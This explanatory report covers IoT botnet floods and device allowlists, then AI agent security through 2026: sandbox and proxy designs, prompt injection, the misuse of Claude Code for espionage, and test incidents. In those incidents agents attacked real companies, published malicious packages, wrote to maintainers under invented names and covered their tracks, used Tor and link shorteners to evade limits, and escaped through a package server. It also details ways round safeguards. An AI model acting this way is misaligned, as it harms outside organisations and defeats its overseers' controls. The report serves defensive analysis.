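On 21 September 2016, Mirai sent 623 gigabits a second to the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who writes about computer crime. A month later it attacked Dyn, a company that looked up internet names for other businesses, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues thought the attacker was probably aiming at Sony's PlayStation network, which used Dyn's servers, and disrupted the other companies by accident.

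Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later estimated that the attack on Krebs cost the owners of 24,000 devices about $324,000 in extra electricity and internet traffic, or $13.50 per device (Krebs on Security, 2018). Krebs believed that the attacker had paid a few hundred dollars to rent part of the botnet, and that defending against such a flood would probably cost millions of dollars. Each million equals about $42 per device. His estimate of the defence cost is only a rough guess, but it fits Anderson's argument that owners bear too little of the harm to pay for preventing it. Many owners probably lost less than $13.50, since a home connection with a flat monthly price costs no more when a camera sends extra data.

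The manufacturers had little reason to act either. In his blog post *Security Economics of the Internet of Things* (2016), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued that buyers cared about price and features, while sellers had already moved on to newer models. He compared insecure devices to "invisible pollution" and concluded that only governments could solve the problem.

### Aisuru and the floods of 2025 and 2026

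By 2025, nine years after Mirai, botnets of household devices could send floods of traffic about fifty times as large as Mirai's. Cloudflare (2025), a company that shields websites from attacks, estimated that a botnet called Aisuru controlled between one and four million machines. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* lists routers, video recorders, cameras and firewall appliances among them. Distributors rented out parts of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Its floods also disrupted internet providers that were not the targets, because their customers' infected devices sent so much traffic at once.

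In November 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026), Aisuru and a related botnet called Kimwolf sent a flood that peaked at 31.4 terabits a second and lasted 35 seconds. If one to four million devices had shared the traffic equally, each would have sent 8 to 31 megabits a second at the peak, which many home connections can carry. In so short a time, a device's owner might notice nothing, and the target's staff cannot respond. Cloudflare's systems blocked the flood automatically. A company with a single server needs to rent this kind of protection.

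On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together contained more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes the seizure of their command servers, the approach that had worked against Coreflood.

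The effect of the seizures is hard to judge from Cloudflare's counts. Cloudflare (2026), the report on the first half of the year, counts 130 floods above one terabit a second in the first quarter and 805 in the second, immediately after the seizures. Cloudflare (2026), the report on the third quarter, counts 251 and suggests that the police action may explain the fall. If so, the benefit took months to appear. Meanwhile, attackers had made more use of reflection, and new botnets built on Mirai's code had begun to replace the old ones. Neither report gives a peak above 31.4 terabits a second.

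### A list of contacts from the manufacturer

Unlike a phone or a web browser, a camera has only a few jobs, and its manufacturer knows in advance which machines it needs to contact. In March 2019 the internet's standards body published RFC 8520, which defines the Manufacturer Usage Description, or MUD. When a device joins a network, it sends the web address of a file that its manufacturer has written. A program called a MUD manager, often on the router, downloads the file, checks the manufacturer's digital signature and turns the contents into firewall rules that form an allowlist for that device.

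A policy for a home camera might contain these rules:

| Connection started by | Other party | Protocol and port | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | video.maker.example | TCP 443 | store recordings |
| Camera | updates.maker.example | TCP 443 | fetch new software |
| Camera | the home's name server | UDP 53 | look up the names above |
| Camera | time.maker.example | UDP 123 | set the clock |
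| Devices in the home | Camera | TCP 443 | watch the live picture |

With these rules in place, the router would have blocked Mirai at several points. Nobody outside the home could have tried the factory password. Even if an infected laptop inside the home had broken into the camera, the camera could not have searched random addresses for new victims, contacted Mirai's servers or flooded Krebs's website. An intruder with full control of the camera could not have changed the rules, because they would have been on the router.

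An infected camera can still flood its own manufacturer's servers, which the list allows it to contact. If the manufacturer rents space from a hosting company, firewall rules based on IP addresses may also let the camera reach other customers who share those addresses. The simplest version of the standard does not verify that a device has sent the correct web address, so an intruder might point the router to a more permissive file for a different product. MUD also offers little protection when the router itself is compromised, as many home routers were by Mirai and Aisuru.

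Few manufacturers have published such files, and few home routers look for them. NIST and its industry partners built four working systems for a guide published in 2021, but relied largely on development boards because so few finished products supported the standard. *Clear as MUD* (Hamza and colleagues, University of New South Wales, 2018) worked around the shortage by generating files from the recorded traffic of 28 household devices. Someone still has to check these files, because a recording can miss rare but necessary connections, such as an emergency update. Manufacturers have to write and maintain the files and router makers have to add the software, but much of the benefit goes to strangers.

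### European law on harm to other networks

Governments can require manufacturers to make that effort. Since April 2024, British law has banned giving every unit of a consumer product the same factory password. This makes devices harder to take over, which indirectly protects strangers. Two European Union laws deal more directly with harm to others.

Under a clause in the Radio Equipment Directive of 2014, equipment must not harm the network "nor misuse network resources" in a way that causes an unacceptable loss of service. The clause had no practical effect until the European Commission decided which products it covered. A Commission regulation of 2022 applied it to radio equipment that can communicate over the internet, directly or through another device. The regulation took effect on 1 August 2025, a year later than planned. The clause covers phones, wireless cameras and Wi-Fi routers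 sold in the EU from that date, but not medical devices or equipment that connects only by cable.

Manufacturers can show that they comply by following a European standard, EN 18031-1. The Commission accepted the standard, but with the reservation that manufacturers cannot rely on it alone if users can leave the device without a password, which is directly relevant to Mirai. The standard also requires routers and similar equipment, but not cameras, to detect signs of denial-of-service attacks in the traffic they carry.

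The Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on 10 December 2024, is much broader. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, with or without radio. Manufacturers must minimise the harm their products do to "the availability of services provided by other devices or networks". They must also repair security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The design requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and manufacturers that breach them face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

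The duty to protect others concerns availability, so it fits floods better than break-ins. If an intruder uses a camera to steal records from a stranger's database, the database may remain available. Other parts of the act, such as the requirement for secure default settings, make the intruder less likely to get into the camera. The act does not specify how a manufacturer should limit the harm its devices do to others. A company could publish a MUD file or cap how fast its camera sends data, but it might decide from its own risk assessment that neither is necessary.

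Both laws place these duties on the companies that make and sell products. Products that reach the EU market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the act's design requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later. Neither law requires owners to replace devices they already have, so a camera bought before that date can stay on a home network, with any flaws it has, for as long as it works.

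## AI agents with command lines and network access, 2023 to mid-2026

An AI agent might use a command line to repair a program and later a browser to compare train fares, so nobody can list in advance everything it will connect to, as a manufacturer can for a camera. Experimental agents such as AutoGPT attracted attention in 2023. By 2026 many programmers let Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex run commands on their computers. OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that can use its owner's files, email and command line, came out in November 2025 and had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub by May 2026.

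### From a request to a running command

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, set out the loop that such agents run. Suppose a user asks an agent why a program fails its tests:

1. The agent's software sends the model the request and a description of the available tools.
2. The model replies with text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it, for example the command line and the command "npm test".
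3. The software checks this proposal against its rules and may ask the user to approve it.
4. The software starts the command as an ordinary program. The operating system gives it the rights of the user's account, or the narrower rights of a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach.
5. The software adds the command's output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which proposes another step or finishes.

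The model only produces text and has no rights on the computer. The agent's software checks the proposed command, and the operating system checks each file and connection the running command requests. If the command starts a script that contacts thousands of other people's machines, the operating system receives the same "connect" calls it would from a hijacked web server, and by default it allows them.

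Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, and the agent's software to the kernel. A kernel runs with more rights than the programs it checks, so they cannot rewrite it. All four OpenClaw-style agents that the researchers examined lacked this protection, because the code that controlled access to files ran with the same rights as the code that handled incoming messages.

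### What the makers' protections cover

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it changes files or runs most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" stop paying attention. A prompt shows the command but not its effects, so someone who approves "npm test" approves whatever the project's test script does, including any connections it makes. A prompt also works only if the software waits for the answer. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a flaw, since repaired, that let early versions of Claude Code run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the project.

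Both companies' agents can hand approvals to another model. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex has an optional reviewer that checks for data leaks, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. The reviewer might well classify an attack on a stranger's server as destructive, but searching the internet for vulnerable machines doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model judges whether actions are safe. Anthropic made this mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a page on the programmer's blog.

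File limits mainly protect the user. By default, Codex can write only to the project's directory and temporary directories. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar sandbox for Claude Code, but it is off unless the user turns it on. Sandboxed commands can still read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and access tokens, unless the user forbids it. Blocking access to these files also protects other people, because an agent can use a stolen token to act on their systems. Sandboxed commands cannot edit the settings that define their limits, which protects other people too.

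Network limits do more to protect strangers' machines. Codex turns network access off by default. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the command's behalf. The proxy checks the name of each requested host against an allowlist that starts empty, and the user or, in auto mode, the reviewing model must approve any new name. UDP traffic cannot leave the sandbox, which rules out Slammer's method of spreading and the most common of Mirai's floods. Anthropic designed these limits to protect the user from a misled agent that might leak sensitive information or download malware, but a proxy that refuses unknown destinations also protects the owners of those destinations.

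The proxy has several gaps. It covers only shell commands. Claude Code's web-fetching tool follows separate rules, and additional tool servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask for approval to rerun it outside. The proxy also doesn't read encrypted traffic by default. Anthropic warns that a program could therefore use domain fronting, in which it names a permitted host when it opens the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. A delivery network that serves both hosts may pass the request to the second.

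OpenAI's cloud version of Codex can also limit the types of web request an agent makes. *Agent internet access* describes a setting that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which programs normally use to fetch or ask about a page, and blocks types such as POST and PUT, which send data or change something. OpenAI lists leaks of code and secrets among the risks it wants to reduce. The limit also protects other sites, because it stops an agent from submitting most forms or publishing software. But an agent could still flood any permitted site with GET requests, and some break-ins need only a specially written web address.

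### Text that takes over an agent

An attacker can get past many of these protections without breaking any software. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text in material an agent reads, and the text makes the agent follow the attacker instead of its user. The model receives the user's request, any web pages and the output of every command as one long sequence of text. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

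OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a problem reported on GitHub. The report says that a script fails and asks the reader to run it. The script sends the project's latest commit message, a programmer's note about a change, to the attacker's server. The attacker could instead have written a script that tries passwords on a hospital's server. In either case, Codex would run the script with permissions the user had already granted.

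The Morris worm had to overflow a buffer to run its instructions through the finger service, but in OpenAI's example the model, the command line and the operating system all work as designed. The agent becomes a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The compiler's customer could choose only a file name, while whoever writes the injected text can propose any action the agent's tools allow. Injected text can also outlast the task, because OpenClaw-style agents keep notes for later sessions, and Pirch and colleagues point out that malicious text may end up in them.

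Companies sell filters meant to detect injected instructions. Willison distrusts them and calls a detection rate of 95 percent "very much a failing grade" in web security. If a filter catches 95 percent of attempts and an attacker plants 20 different texts where an agent will read them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, assuming the filter's errors are independent. The model may still ignore a text that gets through, but an attacker can also test texts against the filter beforehand and use only those that work.

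### An operator who intends the attack

In operator misuse, the user wants the agent to attack, whereas prompt injection turns an agent against its user's wishes. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

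The group's staff chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen passwords on other machines. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Claude also invented some results, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check what it reported.

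No permission system on the group's own computers would have stopped this, because the tools were mostly ordinary, freely available security programs and the attackers themselves would have answered any approval prompts. That left Claude's training to refuse harmful requests and Anthropic's monitoring of its customers. The group got around the training by claiming to work for security firms testing defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. The monitoring eventually detected the group, and Anthropic banned its accounts over the ten days after the investigation began. If the group had run a model on its own hardware, no provider would have been monitoring its use.

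### An agent that goes beyond its task

An agent can also cause harm when nobody intends any. Rashidi describes an experiment that counted unrequested actions in about 7,500 runs, using 500 harmless tasks, four agent products and six models. Claude Code's rate of such actions was 0.0 percent when its instructions included a sentence saying what it was authorised to do, and 17.1 percent without that sentence. The agent had permission for everything it did, so an access check would not have flagged any of it. The figure covers unrequested actions of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would interfere with a stranger's machine. But it suggests that agents are poor at working out the limits of a task for themselves, a weakness that mattered in the break-ins at outside organisations later in 2026.

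A more serious case occurred at the Chinese technology company Alibaba while it was training an agent called ROME with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. According to the developers' technical report, a firewall run by Alibaba's cloud division flagged traffic from the training servers. Some of it was probing machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured firewall. But the alarms continued, and when the team compared their times with the training records, it found that the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was calling tools and running code.

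In one instance, ROME set up a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection opened from inside the network that lets an outside machine send commands back in. It also used some of the company's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts included no instruction to do either. The developers considered the behaviour a side effect of training an agent that was free to use tools.

The harm seems to have fallen mostly on Alibaba, which lost computing power and had its defences weakened. The developers did not report a break-in at another company. The incident still matters to outsiders because the agent's code could reach an outside address. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop a reverse tunnel, because the connection starts from within. Alibaba found the problem because its firewall also monitored outgoing traffic and ran outside the environment where the agent could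 execute code.

### An allowlist with three destinations

One precaution is to allow an agent only the connections its job needs. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes such a system at a healthcare technology company where Maiti is a security executive. Of the company's nine agents, those in research and development could reach only their model provider, GitHub and a project-tracking service. The network blocked and logged attempts to connect to anything else. Maiti's stated purpose was to keep patients' records from leaking.

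Consider a similar agent that maintains the code of an online shop. It may contact a code host, a package registry (a public library of software components) and its model provider. It holds the programmer's credentials for the first two. This allowlist rules out a great deal. The agent cannot try passwords on a stranger's server, search random addresses for vulnerable machines or flood a website that is not on the list. An intruder who takes it over cannot connect it directly to a botnet's command server. Some harm to strangers is still possible through the permitted services:

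| Permitted destination | Why the agent needs it | Possible harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Code host | fetch the shop's code and save changes | spam in other people's projects, or harmful changes to any project the credentials cover |
| Package registry | download components | a harmful new version of a package that others install |
| Model provider | get the model's next step | requests to other sites through the provider's own web tools, if the account includes them |

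Code hosts such as GitHub also run programs for their users, for example to test each change, on machines that can usually connect to the whole internet. An agent allowed to change a project's test instructions can use those machines to make connections that its own proxy would refuse.

A proxy that checks only host names cannot prevent these abuses, because downloading a package and publishing one may both go to the same host, but more detailed checks can. For the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic uses a proxy that handles all traffic with the code host. It checks, among other things, that the agent is saving changes only to the project branch the user configured, and only then adds the real credential, which never enters the sandbox. This is close to Hardy's idea of a capability, since the agent can make one kind of change in one place. OpenAI's limit on request types would block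 publishing to the registry, but it would also interfere with useful work, because Git, the program most developers use to exchange code, sends a POST request even to download a project over the web.

Such checks take effort to build for each service, and a company has to keep the list current. According to Maiti, rules based on network addresses need regular updates because large services often change their addresses, and developers ask for exceptions when an agent temporarily needs something new. OpenAI offers a ready-made list of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need, which saves that work. It includes github.com, npmjs.org, google.com and azure.com. The last two belong to companies that host services for very many customers, so the list lets an agent reach services run by far more than 70 organisations.

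### A worm with valid credentials

In September 2025 a worm spread through npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, without needing an AI agent. It used little more than the permitted actions in the example. Security companies called it Shai-Hulud, after the name it gave to the GitHub projects where it published the data it stole.

When a developer installed an infected package, a script in the package started automatically, as npm allows. The script searched the developer's machine for credentials. If it found a token for publishing to npm, it added itself to packages that the developer maintained and published new versions of them. Anyone who installed one of those versions ran the script too. The worm infected more than 500 packages before GitHub, which owns npm, removed them. In November a second version infected hundreds more.

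The registry accepted the infected packages because each came with a valid token from an account that had the right to publish it. Like Cohen's virus, the worm used the rights of whoever ran it, but it spread between organisations through a public service. An allowlist containing only npm and GitHub would have let the worm publish itself and post the stolen credentials.

Current agents offer partial protection. Users of Claude Code's sandbox can hide files and tokens from commands, but only those they list. Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts work. But it first runs a setup stage with full internet access and the secrets available, and this stage often installs packages. An infected package installed then would have everything the worm needs before any of the limits on the agent apply.

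In September 2025, GitHub responded by announcing plans to change what the registry accepts, with shorter-lived publishing tokens and stronger checks on who is publishing. The registry is a better place for these checks than millions of developers' computers because it can require them for everyone, including people whose machines have no sandbox.

### Two rules for safe combinations

Because nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, some designers try to limit what an injected agent could do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, collect the user's data and send it out. Willison advises users to avoid the combination.

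Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025, partly inspired by Willison's post. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent may do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. The rule is broader than Willison's post because it covers harmful changes as well as data theft.

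The table applies both rules to four imaginary agents that work without supervision.

| Agent | Untrusted content | Private data or sensitive systems | Outside communication | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Able to attack strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | yes | yes | yes | fails | fails | yes |
| Offline reader of company files | yes | yes | no | passes | passes | no |
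| Web researcher with a command line and open network | yes | no | yes | passes | passes | yes |
| Agent running only its operator's instructions, with open network | no | no | yes | passes | passes | yes |

The web researcher holds nothing worth stealing, so it satisfies both rules. But any page it reads could contain instructions to attack another site, and its network access would let it try. The last agent reads no untrusted content, so prompt injection is not a concern, but its operator can misuse it or it can go beyond its task.

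Willison offered the trifecta only as a way to keep an attacker from stealing "your data", and the web researcher is safe in that respect. Meta's rule has a wider aim. Soon after Meta published it, Willison objected that untrusted input combined with the ability to change things could do harm even without private data. Meta replied that "sensitive systems" meant more than private information, and changed the label for that combination in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

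A rule to protect strangers would have to be based on which outside systems the agent can contact and what it can do to them, regardless of what data it holds. Extending the Rule of Two to count every machine the agent can reach as a sensitive system would not be enough. The web researcher would then have all three properties and need supervision, but so would almost any agent with open network access that reads web pages, and the rule would no longer separate risky designs from ordinary ones. It would also still allow the agent that reads only its operator's instructions to run unsupervised.

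### What researchers counted and tested in 2026

Research on agents has also concentrated on protecting their users. Rashidi collected 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the security of the environments agents run in, checked each against its published abstract and sorted them into 17 categories. Six papers dealt mainly with access control, five with isolation and one with network egress control. The egress paper is largely about privacy. It proposes a filter that rewrites messages from other agents into a fixed format and removes unnecessary detail from what the user's agent sends out. The count somewhat understates the attention to networks, because Rashidi gave each paper only one category. One of the isolation papers, for example, describes a way to control browser agents through their web requests.

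*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Six came with no statement of the threat they addressed. Of the other 15, three were meant only to stop data leaks, and 12 were meant to control the agent's actions in general. The review has no category for harm to third parties, though a system that controls actions in general could prevent such harm if its user thinks to forbid it. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents and found that four relied at least partly on frequent approval prompts. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, operates a browser on a remote machine, and they could find no way to set permissions for that browser.

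Pirch and colleagues tested whether agent products restrict network traffic. They installed four popular OpenClaw-style agents on separate virtual machines, recorded each agent's operating-system activity, and restored the machine to a clean state before each of 16 attacks. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

| Agent | Network filtering | Fetched any web address for an attacker | Sent unauthorised messages |
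|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | none | yes | yes |
| Nanobot | none | yes | yes |
| IronClaw | partial | yes | yes |
| NemoClaw | full | no | yes |

IronClaw's allowlist covers only some of the agent's tools, and an attacker needs just one that it does not cover. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a container and filters everything that leaves it. This stopped the web requests but not the messages, presumably because they went through a chat service that the agent was allowed to use. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries, which favours the attacker, and they mostly used a single model, so the results show that the attacks can work but not how often they would. When they repeated the tests on IronClaw with two other models, most of the attacks still worked.

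Commercial products built under stricter review had similar problems. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, report on two that their team at IBM tried to break into in 2025. One was an assistant that fixed reported problems in GitHub projects. The testers hid instructions in a problem report, formatted so that the model could read them but people viewing the page could not. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list. Its developers had banned the option that lets "find", a program for locating files, start other programs, but they had missed a second option that does the same. The testers used such gaps to run their own code and open a connection from the assistant's container to an outside server.

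Other lists of forbidden commands fail in the same way. Rashidi cites a study that collected 1,709 lists from GitHub and had a model look for ways around each one. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of trick. A rule about where connections may go avoids this problem because it applies no matter which program opens them.

The other product let customers build their own agents and ran their code in a container with no limit on outgoing connections. When the testers asked for code that would connect back to one of their machines, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. Eykholt and colleagues recommend restricting such containers to approved destinations, to prevent data leaks, remote control by an intruder and the spread of an attack to neighbouring systems. They did not test what happens when a customer deliberately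 builds a malicious agent, because that would not reveal a flaw in the platform, though it would make little difference to the owner of a server attacked by such an agent whether the platform had a flaw.

The developers of the GitHub assistant had relied on the company's existing monitoring to catch unusual activity. The monitoring did not flag the testers' activity because the traffic came from the company's own trusted services, not from an outside address.

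## AI agents attack outside organisations, 2026

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into the computers of outside organisations. Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability. The usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret string, the flag. To measure a model's full ability, testers switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public version. The limits on the test network are then the main protection for everyone else. Some testers had opened that network on purpose, and others had left it open by mistake. In the largest case, the agents found a way round a block.

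### Tests with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. These were nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, about a fifth, and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the actions were part of a single line of activity, so these shares are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere.

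Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge by adding malicious code to a public open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. It opened a GitHub account and submitted the code as a pull request, the usual way for outsiders to propose a change. It then researched the project's maintainers, wrote to them under invented names and used a second account to vouch for the first. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the change. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

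No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. GitHub lets anyone open an account, send messages and propose code, but it confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the runs as they happened, so an agent that did not use Tor might have continued for longer.

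### Ordinary tasks on the open web

Some agents caused trouble without being instructed to hack. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) describes the agent's task as health research. According to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, the agent bypassed the portal's access controls and accessed both public and non-public files.

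Australians learned of this only in late September from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October. The company conceded that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

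A group of outside researchers called the Nightingale collective first traced a swarm of agents, apparently OpenAI's, to an obscure German wiki where they had been leaving one another messages. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that researchers later found agents had edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times from May to July, posting links that other agents could use in their own work. Agents had also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

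The agents also searched the web for access keys that people had carelessly published, and used them to query an FBI service for crime statistics. The statistics were public, so the keys only got the agents past limits on automated use. The agents requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, which wrote their queries and somebody's key into a public log.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites. In a statement that Willison quotes, it confirmed edits by OpenAI's agents and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. It also confirmed heavy traffic, including hundreds of thousands of data queries. Three of the researchers who had found the German wiki also reported that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, the public registry for the Ruby programming language.

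Anthropic had similar cases of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups them into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
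- It used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web-fetching tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. According to a New York Times report that Willison quotes, agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in its security tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

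In the link-shortening cases, unlike the rest, the agent evaded a limit on its own system. A short link hides its real destination, so a tool that checks only the address it receives can let the request through. Submitting the visa forms didn't require evading such a limit, because the State Department's website accepts submissions from the public.

### Test networks connected by mistake

Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, ran exercises for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The exercises should have had no internet access, but misconfigurations left them connected, and models from all four developers attacked real organisations.

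After OpenAI disclosed a break-in on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its old tests and found three incidents of its own (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August it found a fourth, from January. In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and had not specified which systems belonged to the exercise.

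One exercise used an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 struggled to reach the practice target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in its September report that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

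An unreleased research model also failed to reach its practice target. It scanned roughly 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's application by well-known methods, but stopped when it concluded that the machine had no connection to the exercise. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

The malicious package came from Mythos 5. During its exercise, the model found a document telling an invented company's staff to install a certain Python package. No package with that name existed on PyPI, the public registry where anyone with an account can publish Python software. The model therefore decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the practice machine to install it.

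The agent needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get an email address. It tried to obtain money for a phone number but failed, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. More than 1,300 of the run's 1,881 actions came between the decision and the first upload.

The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in its first three incidents, it could reach only two, and neither had noticed anything.

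Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN) and promised a full retrospective in a statement to Fortune (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test by Irregular. The site's domain matched the name of the fictional target, much as in the Opus 4.7 case.

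Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies in May. In one case, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Willison quotes, the model guessed passwords until one worked. In the other two, it used credentials found in a public repository. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) notes that Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real, and that the model reportedly retrieved no information. Google had known about the break-ins since July but did not consider them worth disclosing until the Journal approached it in September.

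The same contractor was involved in every case, so these cases are weak evidence that test networks in general are badly isolated. They are better evidence about the models, because models trained by four separate developers all attacked real systems when they had the chance.

### A way out through the package server

OpenAI had blocked direct internet access for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They needed software packages, so OpenAI ran Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, inside its own network. Artifactory fetched packages from the public registries and passed them on to the agents. The agents could therefore send requests to a program that had internet access.

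Flaws in Artifactory, some of them previously unknown to JFrog, let the agents use it to reach addresses unrelated to packages. The server became a confused deputy, like the FTP servers of the 1990s that opened connections to any address a user gave them. OpenAI reports that on 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly, but the outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory.

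Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart also used the package server to communicate, leaving messages for one another in folder names. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

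The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public. They uploaded datasets built to make the company's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Their base for the attack was a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet, so Hugging Face would have seen some of the traffic coming from that unsuspecting customer.

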